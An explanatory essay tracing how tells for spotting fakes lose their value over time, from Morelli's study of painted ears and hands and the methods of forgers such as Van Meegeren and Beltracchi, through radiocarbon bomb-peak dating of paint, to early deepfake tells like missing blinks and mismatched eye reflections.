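# Why artifact-based tells for detecting synthetic media keep expiring

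## What a tell is, and how Morelli used ears and hands

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that a generative model has made or substantially altered. Somebody who wants to know whether an item is synthetic often has only the item to examine, so the judgement has to come from the pixels or the sound. Art historians have had the same problem for centuries. Many old paintings are unsigned, restorers have painted over a good number of them, and a museum that wants to know whether Titian painted a canvas may have little more than the canvas to examine. People in both fields have learned to look for small signs that the maker did not mean to leave, and some signs that once worked have stopped working.

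A *tell* is a feature that appears more often in fakes than in genuine items, or the reverse, which helps tell them apart. Misshapen hands, for instance, were for a while a well-known tell of AI-generated pictures. Formally, a feature F is a tell when P(F | synthetic) and P(F | genuine) differ. Both probabilities can change even if the feature doesn't. P(F | synthetic) depends on which *generators*, the models that produce synthetic items, are in use, so a misshapen hand can be strong evidence one year and weak evidence a few years later. An *artifact* is an unintended trace, visible or statistical, of how a generator works.

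A *detector* is a person or program that judges from the item itself whether it is synthetic. Its *true positive rate* is the share of synthetic items that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of genuine items that it flags. Suppose a program gives each image a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Three synthetic images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine photographs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the program flags everything above 0.5, it catches two of the three synthetic images (a true positive rate of 67%) and wrongly flags one of the three photographs (a false positive rate of 33%). If the threshold is lowered to 0.35, it catches all three synthetic images and still flags only that one photograph.

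Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on it. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. The six images above make nine pairs of one fake and one photograph. The fake has the higher score in eight of them (the exception is a fake at 0.4 and a photograph at 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

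Artifact detection looks for traces that the generator leaves by accident. A *watermark* is a hidden signal that someone deliberately adds to an item for a matching detector to find. *Provenance* is the record of where an item came from and what happened to it, such as ownership papers for art or signed data for digital files. Of the three, only artifact detection needs no cooperation from whoever made or handled the item. It is also the one with the long history in art.

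### Morelli's method

*Connoisseurship* means attributing a work of art to its maker by trained comparison of its features. Giovanni Morelli (1816–1891), an Italian politician with a medical education, wanted to make it more scientific. Between 1874 and 1876 he published a series of articles on Italian painting in a German-language art journal as Ivan Lermolieff, an invented Russian.

Morelli thought that the great galleries had mislabelled many of their pictures, and he blamed the way experts worked. In *Italian Masters in German Galleries*, the 1883 translation of his first book, he gave the example of his late friend Otto Mündler, a connoisseur with a marvellous eye who made grave mistakes because he relied on memory and intuition instead of a regular method. Restoration made attribution even harder. Morelli complained that on many canvases the connoisseur sees only the black mask a restorer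 has laid over the painter's work, and that the only useful guide left is then the master's characteristic way of forming the human figure.

*Morelli, Freud and Sherlock Holmes* (Ginzburg and Davin, 1980), an essay by the historian Carlo Ginzburg, translated by Anna Davin, describes the procedure Morelli proposed. The connoisseur first sets aside the painter's best-known traits, such as the eyes Perugino's figures raise to heaven or the smiles of Leonardo's women, because an imitator will copy them. The connoisseur then examines minor details, especially those that matter least in the style of the painter's own school: ear lobes, fingernails, and the shapes of fingers and toes.

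The connoisseur next studies works of secure authorship by each painter who might have made the disputed picture, and notes the form that each detail takes. *The “New” Giorgione*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis (Uglow, 2011), quotes some of the results from Morelli's last book, *Italian Painters*. Palma Vecchio's ear is large and rounded and ends in a well-defined lobe. Cariani's is also rounded but has no distinct lobe, and Bonifazio's is always long. Botticelli gives his figures square fingernails with black outlines, while Titian makes the ball of the thumb too big. The connoisseur turns to the disputed picture only after collecting these details. If its ears and hands match one painter's and nobody else's, that painter is the likely author.

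The last step relies on habit. Morelli pointed out that most people have favourite words that they use involuntarily and sometimes inappropriately, and that almost every painter has similar peculiarities. A painter who is concentrating on the Virgin's expression draws her ear the way he always draws an ear, "almost unconsciously". Finestre sull'Arte's *How to attribute a painting* adds that Morelli sorted features into classes and gave the least weight to poses, the shape of the face and the fall of drapery, because the most evident features are the most open to influence. A master's typical ear is a tell that marks a genuine work, because it appears regularly in his own pictures and seldom in copies.

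### The Dresden Venus

Morelli's most famous attribution concerns a sleeping nude in the Dresden gallery. The gallery bought the picture in 1699 as a Titian, but by Morelli's day the catalogue listed it as probably a copy by the seventeenth-century painter Sassoferrato. Joseph Crowe and Giovanni Battista Cavalcaselle, the leading historians of Italian painting, accepted this and believed they had found the original in Darmstadt. In his 1880 book, Morelli attributed the Dresden picture to Giorgione, a Venetian who died young in 1510 and left very few works.

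Only a footnote in the argument uses Morelli's method. There he pointed to the shape of the thumb, which he found very different in Giorgione and Titian, and to the pinched pleats of the white cloth. He also pointed to the oval of the face, which he recognised from a Madonna at Castelfranco and another in Madrid, and to a bright streak of light on the distant houses, which he thought typical of Giorgione.

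The main text relies on documents. In 1525, at the house of Jeronimo Marcello, an anonymous Venetian note-taker, whom Uglow identifies as Michiel, saw a canvas of a naked Venus asleep in a landscape. He recorded that Giorgione had painted it and that Titian had finished the landscape and a Cupid. The seventeenth-century writer Carlo Ridolfi described the same picture, with the Cupid at the goddess's feet. The Dresden Venus has no Cupid, but according to the gallery's catalogue, one had been at her feet until restorers removed it because it was too badly damaged. DailyArt's *Sleeping Venus* dates the overpainting to 1837 and reports that X-ray photographs still show fragments of the Cupid.

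So the celebrated success of the ears-and-hands method depended heavily on provenance. Morelli wrote that he had recognised the work as Giorgione's before he learned of the old note, and he may well have done so, but nobody can now tell how much the attribution relied on the thumb rather than the note.

The attribution has lasted, with an amendment. Koja's text on the Dresden gallery, *‘Such magnificence left me bewildered’*, attributes the picture to Giorgione "with the assistance of the young Titian", and the gallery's record on Google Arts & Culture's *Sleeping Venus* page lists Titian as an additional artist. The details used to support the attribution have held up less well. The Prado now attributes the Madrid Madonna to Titian, as Uglow points out, so the oval face that was supposed to indicate Giorgione matched one picture by each man. Uglow also finds the group of houses almost identical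 to buildings in several Titians, as one would expect from the note of 1525. Morelli dropped the footnote from the 1891 edition.

### Why the copyist misses the ear

The best-known summary of the method is in Sigmund Freud's 1914 essay on Michelangelo's Moses. Freud had read Morelli before he developed psychoanalysis. In the passage, which Ginzburg and Davin reprint, he credits Morelli with turning attention from a picture's general impression to fingernails, ear lobes, halos and other trifles "which the copyist neglects to imitate" and which every artist executes in his own way.

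That sentence contains two conditions. The artist must draw the detail consistently and differently from other artists, and the copyist must fail to reproduce it. The second condition depends on what the copyist pays attention to, so it can become false even if the ears in the genuine paintings stay the same.

Defenders of Morelli have mostly argued for the first condition. Some critics thought it odd to look for a painter's personality where he made the least effort. The art historian Edgar Wind answered that modern psychology supported Morelli, since people's inadvertent gestures reveal their character better than a prepared posture. Wind also compared the characteristic trifles to a criminal's fingerprints and said that any gallery Morelli studied began to look like a rogues' gallery. The fingerprint comparison suggests too much, because a painter can learn to reproduce Botticelli's square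 fingernails by studying them, which is impossible with someone else's fingerprints.

Spector, in *The Method of Morelli and Its Relation to Freudian Psychoanalysis*, shows how demanding even the first condition is. Freud used small slips as symptoms of a state of mind, so it did not matter to him if two people showed the same symptom, or if one person showed different symptoms at different times. Either would have been a failure for Morelli, who needed details that stay fixed within one painter's work and vary between painters.

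The second condition gets less attention but matters more. Morelli seems to have believed a stronger version of it than Freud did. In a passage that Spector quotes, Morelli wrote that copyists can never have any character or style, because the forms in their works do not come from an idea of their own. A tell should last indefinitely if copyists are *unable* to reproduce the telling details, but only until someone points those details out if they merely *neglect* them. Morelli's reasoning fits neglect much better. He told connoisseurs to disregard Leonardo's smile because imitators copy it so readily, and there is no obvious reason why someone who can copy the smile could not also copy an ear lobe.

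In 1764 Johann Joachim Winckelmann, the historian of ancient art, had already recommended using ears to tell antique sculpture from later restorations. He wrote that ancient sculptors worked on no part of the head more diligently, whereas Morelli relied on ears because the original maker had taken hardly any trouble over them. Both could be right, because in each case the later maker treated the ear differently from the original one. The two cases therefore don't establish a general rule about ears.

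Morelli's books also included drawings of typical ears and hands, so anyone who bought a copy could see the list of neglected details. In time, those readers included forgers, who prepared their work with the examiner in mind.

### Objections to the method

Contemporaries called the method mechanical, a trick that would let any gallery visitor reattribute any picture. Its fiercest opponent was Wilhelm Bode of the Berlin museums. History Today's *The Birth of Giovanni Morelli* describes a long, bitter battle between the two men while the new nations of Europe competed for Renaissance pictures. Ginzburg and Davin suspect that many who disparaged the method quietly kept using it.

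The charge fits the diagrams better than it fits the text Morelli wrote around them. He described his procedure as an aid to identifying a picture's author, warned that the eye needs very long practice, and meant the procedure for true artists, not imitators. He said it worked for painters of the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries, who still let bone and muscle show through the flesh, but failed for the generations after Raphael, whose mannerisms he considered untrustworthy. In an 1889 letter cited by Uglow, he even doubted the diagrams, because he had had to caricature the forms so that the public could understand them.

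Students of Greek pottery, who adopted the approach, have given a fuller reply. *Attic Red-Figure Vase-Painters* denies that there is any rule of thumb. A painter's formulas for ears, eyes and drapery appear, change, merge and vanish with his technique, influences and working speed. They recur often enough to check a general sense of style, but attribution is sound only when it rests on both. This position is sensible, but it limits the method, because if the formulas drift over a career, an ear that does not match is weak evidence that a picture is by someone else.

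Morelli never measured how often his method went wrong. Calculating a true or false positive rate requires a set of pictures whose authors are known for certain from another source, and connoisseurs rarely had one. *Giovanni Morelli e l'estetica positivistica* (D'Angelo, 2017) notes that although Morelli advertised an "experimental method", he corrected himself in a letter of 1879 and called it a method of observation. An 1892 review in The Spectator quoted Morelli on his disagreements with Bode: "What appears black to me is white to him".

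The lack of secure works also causes trouble earlier, when the connoisseur is still listing a painter's typical features. Morelli knew this, and said that he based his judgements on every work by a painter that he could examine. He also urged students to collect photographs and to study drawings, which restorers had mostly left alone. That may be enough for a productive painter, but it was not enough for Giorgione. Morelli accepted three works as beyond doubt, yet, as Uglow shows, he took his list of Giorgione's traits from two other pictures, a pair of small panels in the Uffizi in Florence. The list includes long oval faces, eyes set rather close together and an outstretched forefinger. But pointing fingers are very common in Renaissance narrative painting, and Morelli used the same phrase about the long oval face of a Madonna by Boltraffio. He never described Giorgione's ear, although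 ears are visible in seven of his fourteen original attributions.

A small reference set is also easy to contaminate. In 1890 Morelli attributed a portrait of a woman in the Borghese Gallery to Giorgione, and mentioned her low forehead and the arrangement of the hair at her temples. In 1891 he added a *Nymph and Satyr* to Giorgione's works and listed the same two traits as characteristic of the painter. Scholars now regard the *Nymph and Satyr* as an early work by Dosso Dossi, so Morelli's reference set for Giorgione included another painter's work.

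The most awkward objection is that Morelli may not have followed his own method. Carol Gibson-Wood, a historian of connoisseurship, argued that even in his articles of the 1870s he had little interest in applying a particular procedure or showing the basis for his judgements, and she treated the Borghese portrait as a vivid illustration. By Morelli's account, or at least his Russian alter ego's, the decisive moment came when his spirit met the painter's in front of the picture and he knew it was by Giorgione.

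Uglow replies that critics have been looking for the wrong method. Morelli intended to combine the observation of forms with a grasp of the painter's *Geist* (mind and spirit), and by that standard his treatment of Giorgione is consistent. Uglow also thinks Morelli withheld his reasons on purpose, so that readers would find the details for themselves. There is some evidence for this. In January 1881 Morelli's friend Jean Paul Richter sent him a photograph of a print after a painting of Judith. Morelli answered that it had immediately struck him as a genuine Giorgione, and he mentioned the oval of the face, the form and position of the left leg, and the pinched folds of the drapery, none of which appeared in print.

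The letter shows Morelli examining the kind of detail he recommended, but only to support a general impression he had already formed, which is the order he had warned other connoisseurs against. If he usually worked this way, his successes are good evidence that he had a trained eye, but much weaker evidence that ears and thumbs alone would have been enough.

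## How art forgers adapted to the tests used on them

Morelli's method of examining ears and hands could expose copyists only while they neglected those details. Any test has the same weakness if a forger can learn about it and practice passing it in the studio. Buyers of old pictures looked for cracks and wormholes, restorers checked whether solvents and heat would soften the paint, and laboratories later began to identify pigments. Forgers prepared for all of these tests. Most passed the one they had prepared for but were exposed in some other way.

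### Joni, Giunti and artificial age

In the late nineteenth century Siena became the centre of a trade in fake medieval and Renaissance pictures. *Masters of the art of forgery* (Conway Morris, 2004) traces the trade to the unification of Italy, when religious houses closed, indebted families sold their collections, and thousands of old works came onto the market. Foreign collectors soon wanted more of them than existed, and Siena still had craftsmen who could paint in tempera and gild a panel in the traditional way. They usually sold their pictures to dealers as modern imitations, and the dealers resold them as genuine. To get an export licence, the craftsmen had to prove to a local office that a picture was not old.

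The best known of them, Icilio Federico Joni (1866–1946), published his memoirs in 1932. Cerboni Baiardi (2021), in *Tra virtuosismo e truffa*, quotes his instructions for making craquelure, the network of fine cracks expected on an old panel. At first he coated muslin with gesso, the white ground that the old masters used, and rolled the cloth in various directions until the gesso cracked. In a later and better method, he and his colleagues finished the painting, dampened it, marked the back with a pointed tool where they wanted cracks, and rolled the cloth the opposite way to open them. Then they glued it to an old panel. Joni thought the illusion was almost perfect.

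His pupil Umberto Giunti (1886–1970) probably made the *Madonna of the Veil*, which the collector Lord Lee of Fareham bought in 1930 as a Botticelli. Experts hailed it as a masterpiece. Juliet Chippindale, in the National Gallery's *Madonna of the Veil* (2010), describes how Giunti faked its age. Copper resinate, a green pigment, has turned brown in many fifteenth-century paintings, so Giunti painted the foliage behind the Madonna in brown umber. He damaged the surface to produce cracks and losses. The panel also has wormholes, but stress fractures in the paint around them suggest that he drilled them. He took elements from several Botticellis instead of copying one, so there was no single original to compare it with.

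Giunti did all of this to fool someone looking at the picture with the naked eye. After the Second World War, conservators found that the Madonna's robe contained Prussian blue, which came into use only in the early eighteenth century, about two hundred years after Botticelli died. Its grains were also as fine as those in machine-ground commercial paint, whereas painters of Botticelli's time ground their colours by hand. In 1994 a chemical analysis also found cobalt blue, zinc chromate and an opaque green that nobody could buy before 1862. Nobody could have applied the paint before its pigments existed, so any one of these would have been enough to rule out Botticelli. Giunti had taken more trouble over browning the leaves than over the chemistry of the blue, presumably because he never expected anyone to analyse it.

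In 1923 the National Gallery in London bought another fake of this kind, a profile portrait of three members of a noble family, as a work of the late fifteenth century. This one did undergo a physical test. Marjorie Wieseman, in the National Gallery's *Portrait Group* (2010), recounts that doubts arose and that in April 1924 the restorer A. H. Buttery applied heat and pure solvent to parts of the picture. He barely disturbed the varnish, and declared the painting unquestionably genuine. The gallery announced that its antiquity "was again conclusively demonstrated".

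An investigation in 1996 explained the hardness. The forger, who some scholars suspect was Joni or Giunti, had covered the paint with shellac (an insect resin) mixed with pine resin, then with tinted glue and another varnish. The shellac also cracked the paint beneath it as it dried and shrank, producing craquelure. The paint contained four pigments that did not exist before the nineteenth century.

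Buttery had treated passing the test as proof that a picture was old. Soft paint is good evidence that a picture is recent, but hard paint is good evidence of age only if forgers can't make it, and by 1924 at least one of them could.

### Van Meegeren's Bakelite

In the first half of the twentieth century, the usual test of a painting's age was a more formal version of what Buttery did. According to Winterthur's *Han van Meegeren*, an examiner wiped the surface with a little alcohol and tried to push a heated needle into the paint. If paint came off on the swab, or the needle went in easily, the picture was new.

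By the 1920s, a forger in the Netherlands had found a way to make paint that resisted alcohol, though not water. A review of two books on Van Meegeren in The New York Review of Books describes a group of fake Vermeers and Frans Halses painted with a gelatine-based medium instead of oil. Alcohol did not dissolve it, but a drop of water sank straight in and raised a blob, which doesn't happen with a genuine old oil painting. Wilhelm von Bode, Morelli's old opponent, still certified a *Lacemaker* from the group in 1927, and it hung in Washington's National Gallery of Art as a Vermeer until the 1970s. The biographer Jonathan Lopez thinks that Han van Meegeren (1889–1947), a Dutch portrait painter, made several of these pictures. The reviewer finds the evidence rather convincing but keeps an open mind.

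By the mid-1930s Van Meegeren had found a much better method. He mixed his colours with Bakelite, an early plastic, which set hard enough to resist both the alcohol and the needle. According to Keazor's *Das System Han van Meegerens* (2014), he worked for seven months on the first of his famous fake Vermeers, the *Supper at Emmaus*, and painted it on an old canvas with materials that were historically correct apart from the plastic. Nobody looked for Bakelite because nobody suspected that a painting, even a forged one, might contain it.

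Van Meegeren prepared just as carefully for the experts. Most known Vermeers are domestic scenes, but an early *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary* had made scholars wonder whether Vermeer had painted other religious pictures, now lost. They also wondered whether he had been to Italy. The *Supper at Emmaus* seemed to confirm both possibilities, because it was a biblical scene with a composition plainly derived from Caravaggio. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, the leading authority, acclaimed it as Vermeer's masterpiece and dated it close to the *Martha and Mary*, the picture that had given Van Meegeren the idea. The Boijmans museum in Rotterdam paid 520,000 guilders for it.

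The choice of subject also helped because experts had hardly any genuine religious Vermeers for comparison. When more biblical "Vermeers" appeared, as Keazor points out, people compared them with the *Supper at Emmaus* and its successors. They matched because the same man had painted them all. Morelli's list of Giorgione's traits had the same fault on a smaller scale, because he had included a picture by Dosso Dossi. Comparison with his own fakes helped van Meegeren so much that he could become careless, and his later fakes look less and less like Vermeer.

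No test caught him. In 1945 the Dutch authorities accused him of collaborating with the enemy because he had sold one of the pictures to Hermann Göring through intermediaries, and he defended himself by confessing to forgery. People believed him only after he painted another "Vermeer" in front of witnesses. The museum director who had bought the *Supper at Emmaus* went on insisting it was genuine until he died in 1984.

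The Bakelite that Van Meegeren used to hide the age of his paint has since become evidence against him. In 1960 a donor gave the Courtauld in London a copy of Dirck van Baburen's *The Procuress*, believing that Van Meegeren had painted it. A scientific analysis in 2009 found no modern pigments, so the picture might still have been old. A later analysis found Bakelite, which no seventeenth-century painter could have used. Van Meegeren is the only forger known to have used it, so he very probably painted the picture, and the Courtauld now attributes it to him. That attribution would weaken if another forger were found to have used Bakelite.

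### Hebborn's paper

A hot needle is no use for testing a drawing, so examiners check the paper, the ink and the style. Eric Hebborn (1934–1996), an English artist and dealer who lived in Rome, took care with all three. The journalist Geraldine Norman exposed his fakes in *The Times* in 1978. In *Drawn to forgery*, Norman (1996) introduced extracts from the handbook for forgers that Hebborn had published shortly before his death.

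Hebborn got period paper from second-hand booksellers, who sometimes had old ledgers with blank leaves. He also bought poor-quality old drawings and rubbed them out. The glue in such paper has broken down, so new ink spreads as it would on blotting paper, and he told his readers to treat the sheet with gelatine first. He gave them a recipe for iron-gall ink, a list of ten safe pigments, and a table of dates: wove paper from 1755, steel pen nibs from 1831, wood fibre in paper from 1880. An examiner could use the same table to catch anachronisms.

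He often chose the paper before the artist. After buying some large, heavy eighteenth-century sheets in London, he looked for an artist of that century who sometimes drew on a large scale, and settled on Piranesi. His forged Piranesi ended up in Denmark's national gallery.

Hebborn left it to other people to attribute his drawings. According to The Art Newspaper (1991), his autobiography set out an "unwritten moral code" under which he would sell only to recognised experts or people acting on expert advice, and would offer no attribution of his own unless an expert had been consulted. His handbook similarly advises treating dealers as scholars, keeping quiet and letting them decide what the drawing is. This gave Hebborn some legal cover and may also have made the fakes more persuasive, since an expert who believed he had discovered a Van Dyck had his reputation invested in it.

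Several experts had grown suspicious by the mid-1970s, and a mistake Hebborn made with paper helped confirm their doubts. He had used the same paper for two early Italian drawings supposedly by different artists, one in the National Gallery in Washington and the other in the Pierpont Morgan Library in New York. Either drawing might have passed on its own, but it was hard to explain why two artists would have shared a supply of paper. No one knows how many of his fakes remain undetected. Hebborn claimed to have made about 1,100, but Norman points out that he mischievously listed genuine drawings among them.

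### Beltracchi and titanium white

The German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi, born in 1951, specialised in early twentieth-century art. He knew that a laboratory would look for pigments that were too modern, which Giunti apparently had not known. According to The New Republic's *The Secret to All Great Art Forgeries*, Beltracchi searched old exhibition catalogues for lost paintings known only by their titles, painted pictures to fit them, and invented a family collection to explain where they had been.

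Forgers of work from this period have to avoid titanium white, a pigment that came into use only around 1920. Michalska (2012), in *How the detection of titanium white gave away Beltracchi*, reports a lecture in which the scientist Nicholas Eastaugh said that Beltracchi analysed pigments for it himself. Beltracchi also claims that by the time of his arrest in 2010 he was sending finished works to laboratories to see if they were "science proof". He was therefore running the examiner's test first, and could in principle discard whatever failed.

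Beltracchi's precautions failed with *Rotes Bild mit Pferden* ("Red Picture with Horses"), a supposed work by the Expressionist Heinrich Campendonk. Eastaugh said that the titanium white was in a painted sketch on the back. According to The New Republic, Beltracchi had bought a tube of zinc white, a legitimate nineteenth-century pigment, without realising that it might also contain titanium. Both accounts may be true, if he used that tube for the sketch. In either case, he knew about the test and had tried to pass it. A slightly more careful forger would probably have succeeded, which makes his exposure much less reassuring than Giunti's.

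### Did forgers study Morelli?

It seems likely that some forgers learned to get ears and hands right, as people sometimes say, since Morelli's diagrams were in print. But direct evidence is hard to find. The New Republic's article begins its history with Morelli and argues that the great forgers corrupt the methods experts rely on, but the tricks it describes involve plastic, pigments, documents and Bredius's theory about Vermeer, not ears.

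Hebborn should be the best witness to Morelli's influence on forgers, because he was writing for other forgers and had thought hard about what impresses scholars. Norman's extracts cover paper, ink, colours, signatures and salesmanship but never mention Morelli, though a newspaper's selection of recipes is weak evidence about the rest of the book. The extracts also show why Morelli's influence would be difficult to trace. Hebborn recommended combining parts of different originals, and he made one Leonardo-like drawing by combining an unfinished chalk drawing at Windsor with the *Lady with an Ermine* and a head by one of Leonardo's pupils. A forger who works this way will carry over how the originals form a hand or an eyelid, whether or not he has heard of Morelli.

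The passage that Cerboni Baiardi quotes from Joni's memoirs is about cracks. She comes closer to the claim that forgers learned from Morelli with a 1907 article by Ilario Mario Palmarini, an Italian official and writer, who marvelled that Siena's forgers had absorbed the old masters' character in every detail, including their errors and defects. Palmarini does not name Morelli there, although the remark sounds like him, and a forger who had spent years restoring Sienese panels hardly needed a book to learn how Sienese painters drew a hand. The University of Chicago Press summarises the argument of Lenain's history of art forgery as a contest in which the forger's skill has kept pace with the science of deciphering an artist's unique characteristics. That argument concerns the contest as a whole, and a forger could keep pace without reading Morelli.

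There is even a little evidence that forgers failed to reproduce the kind of habits Morelli told people to look for. One such habit is how a painter does lips, and Giunti got it wrong. Under the microscope, the lips in the *Madonna of the Veil* have black outlines, whereas Botticelli used madder lake, a red. Van Meegeren did no better. In 1947 the art historian Maurits van Dantzig compared details of the *Supper at Emmaus* with details from Vermeer and from Van Meegeren's own paintings. Keazor finds the comparison illuminating, but notes that such findings won general acceptance only after Van Meegeren had confessed.

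The record, then, shows forgers adapting to material tests and to what experts hoped to find. It covers only forgers who were caught or who talked, so it would omit one who learned to paint fingernails as Botticelli did, escaped detection and kept quiet.

### The forger's own taste

Some tells are in a fake from the beginning but become easier to see as it ages. A forger's work reflects the taste of his own time, which his first buyers may not notice because they share it.

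The best-known example is again the *Madonna of the Veil*. While other experts praised it, Kenneth Clark, who became director of the National Gallery in 1934, remarked that the Madonna had "something of the silent cinema star" about her and compared her to Jean Harlow. Cerboni Baiardi reports that Giunti had based the face on his young niece. Wieseman suggests that early viewers of the portrait group discounted its modern look because they were used to it, or took it as proof that Renaissance art was ageless. In 1960 the costume historian Stella Mary Newton showed that the sitters' clothes were anachronistic and could not have been made. The man's chequered cap came from a women's fashion of about 1913, ten years before the gallery bought the picture.

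A forger can hardly prepare for a tell he can't see. The tell may not help the buyer either, who can't wait thirty years for the fashion to look dated before deciding. Clark's remark is encouraging because he made it early and without a laboratory. But it was one man's impression against widespread praise, and only pigment analysis settled the matter.

A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* argues that the timing doesn't fit the common explanation for Van Meegeren's success, which is that his gaunt, heavy-lidded figures, so unconvincing as Vermeers today, suited the taste of the 1930s. The *Supper at Emmaus* was on show for only a couple of years before the war forced it into storage, eventually in limestone caves near Maastricht. The later fakes came onto the market during the occupation, when buyers were under pressure and the attribution of every new picture depended on one that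 nobody could go and look at. The deception was exposed within weeks of the war's end, too quickly for a change in taste to explain it.

This argument is persuasive about why people believed in the fakes and then stopped, but the pictures themselves still reflect the taste of their period. The same reviewer finds them exactly like the religious paintings Van Meegeren made under his own name in the 1920s, and thinks that part of what repels people now is a hidden fascist fantasy of Dutch identity. Van Meegeren's contemporaries could have noticed the resemblance if they had seen the pictures side by side and had a reason to compare them.

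### Dating paint by the bomb peak

Pigment analysis gives only an earliest possible date, so it can fail against a forger who uses nothing anachronistic, as Beltracchi tried to do. Radiocarbon dating can give both an earliest and a latest date. Plants absorb carbon from the air, including a tiny proportion of radioactive carbon-14, which decays at a known rate after they die. Researchers report the amount left as F14C, a ratio that equals 1 for a plant growing before industry altered the atmosphere and is lower for older samples.

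Nuclear weapons added a second, much sharper signal. Atmospheric tests from the early 1950s roughly doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in northern air by 1963, when a treaty ended most of them. The concentration then fell as the oceans absorbed the excess and fossil fuel emissions diluted it. This rise and fall is called the *bomb peak*. The oil in an oil painting is pressed from seeds. If its F14C is well above 1, the seeds grew after the tests began, so the painting cannot be older than that.

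In *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating* (2019), Laura Hendriks and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested radiocarbon dating on a village scene signed "Sarah Honn" and dated May 5, 1866. They knew its true date because the American forger Robert Trotter had admitted in court to painting it in 1985. They took a canvas fibre and a chip of paint weighing less than 200 micrograms. The university's release, *Exposing modern forgers* (2019), explains that they chose a spot with only inorganic pigments, so that the carbon would come from the oil, and purified the sample to 10 micrograms of carbon.

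Physics Today's *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art* (2019) dates the canvas to between the late 1600s and the mid-1900s, a range that includes 1866 but is too wide to show whether the canvas dates from that year. The range is wide because natural carbon-14 levels fluctuated so much between about 1700 and 1950 that one measurement can match several dates. The oil came from seeds harvested in either 1958–1961 or 1983–1989, two periods that match because the atmospheric carbon-14 concentration rose and then fell through the same values. Both periods rule out 1866, and the later one includes the year in Trotter's confession. This was a demonstration on one known fake, so it gives no error rate.

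Trotter painted on an old canvas, and Hendriks, Hajdas and colleagues (2021) describe reusing old supports as a familiar forger's method. It worked well against radiocarbon dating for decades, because laboratories needed too much material to date anything but the support. In the 1970s scientists suggested dating the oil, but they would have had to remove several hundred milligrams of paint. Now that a speck is enough, an old canvas no longer protects the forger. Reusing pigment scraped from a worthless old picture doesn't help either, because he would still need a binder made before the bomb tests.

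The method can also go wrong without a forger's involvement, since varnish and later conservation work may make the date less reliable. In a portrait attributed to Modigliani, Hendriks and colleagues found that the paint appeared a hundred years older than the canvas. The cause was paraffin wax, a petroleum product whose carbon-14 decayed long ago. Such contamination makes paint look older, so it could hide a modern fake.

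A more general problem is that the bomb peak is disappearing. *Fading of the 14C bomb peak* (Hajdas, Albrecht and colleagues, *Radiocarbon*, 2025) reports on more than 150 samples of leaves, flowers and grass that students and colleagues collected around the world over ten years. Carbon-14 was declining everywhere, and in some places F14C had already dropped below 1. Burning fossil fuels speeds up the decline because the fuels contain no carbon-14. Trees in cities had 2–3% less carbon-14 than they would in clean air, and trees beside busy roads had up to 10% less.

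Eos' *Radiocarbon's Blast from the Past* reports that the concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere fell below its pre-bomb level in 2021, for the first time since the 1950s. Plants growing that year had about as much carbon-14 as plants from 1955. If emissions stay high, Hajdas and colleagues expect F14C to be around 0.8 by the end of the century. The standard formula for a radiocarbon age is −8033 × ln(F14C) years, so a freshly picked leaf would then appear to be about 1,800 years old.

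Forgers did not cause this, but they may benefit. Fiona Brock, a radiocarbon specialist quoted by Eos, warns that good forgers could use modern paint that gives the same date as a historic work, or at least create enough doubt to complicate a case. Laboratories can use some other isotopes instead. Carbon-13, a stable form of carbon that is also scarce in fossil fuels, can help separate material from before and after the Industrial Revolution, and caesium-137 from the bomb tests can identify samples formed after 1963.

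The loss affects new fakes far more than old ones. The oil in Trotter's village scene keeps the carbon its seeds absorbed in the 1980s, and laboratories will be able to date it for a long time. But they can no longer use the bomb peak to detect a new "1866" picture painted with oil from this year's harvest.

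## Visible flaws in synthetic faces, hands and text

Most visible tells in synthetic media have lasted a few years at best. They came from gaps in what a generator had learned, and developers had good reason to close those gaps whether or not anyone used them for detection. A forger of old masters, by contrast, had to hear about a test and then work out how to pass it, which could take decades.

### Blinking

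In early 2018 a program called DeepFake became publicly available. It replaced one person's face in a video with another's, and "deepfake" soon became the general word for synthetic pictures and videos of people. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018) pointed out in *In Ictu Oculi* that the faces in such videos didn't blink normally, and traced the flaw to the photographs used to train the generators.

A person at rest blinks about 17 times a minute, and each blink lasts between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. At that rate, a camera with an exposure of 1/30 of a second would catch someone blinking in an estimated 7.5% or so of photographs. The share online is much lower, because people rarely post pictures of themselves with their eyes shut. A generator trained on those pictures has hardly any examples of closed eyelids to learn from, so it doesn't produce them.

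Their program finds the face in each frame, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and cuts out the eyes. It then judges whether each eye is open or closed, taking the previous frames into account. It separated open eyes from closed ones with an AUC of 0.99. The researchers also made 49 fake videos and called the results on fakes promising, but they gave no true or false positive rate for detecting them.

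The paper's example of a fake goes six seconds without a blink, which is within the 2 to 10 seconds it gives as the normal interval between blinks for healthy adults. Half a minute without a blink is much better evidence, because a person would normally blink eight or nine times in that period. Even then, people blink far less while reading, at around 4.5 times a minute (the paper has "per second", an obvious slip), and politicians on camera are often reading.

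The diagnosis also gave developers a fix, which was to train on some faces with closed eyes. Many later systems copy head movements and expressions, including blinks, from a "driving" video of a real person. In 2025, Seibold and colleagues' *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* described the blinking test as a way of exploiting a flaw in early generators.

### Eyes, ears and earrings

Many synthetic faces of that period came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish those images from real photographs. Training penalises the generator whenever the discriminator succeeds. The generator learns what faces usually look like, but it is given no explicit rule that the two eyes belong to one person in one room.

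Mismatched eye colour was an early tell, published by Matern and colleagues in 2019. *Improved Optical Flow Estimation Method for Deepfake Videos* reports their explanation that the generator makes a new face by interpolating between faces it has learned, and has to produce two matching eyes. Lyu and colleagues added two finer tells. In 2021 they used reflections on the cornea, since a lamp or window should leave similar bright spots on both eyes. In 2022 they used the outline of the pupil, which is close to a circle or ellipse in a healthy eye but was often ragged in GAN-generated faces. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, still mention corneal reflections and pupil shape as possible signs of a synthetic image.

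The eye tells seem to have disappeared because generators became better at fine detail, rather than through any single repair. A test that requires a clear view of both pupils was also never much use on a small profile picture.

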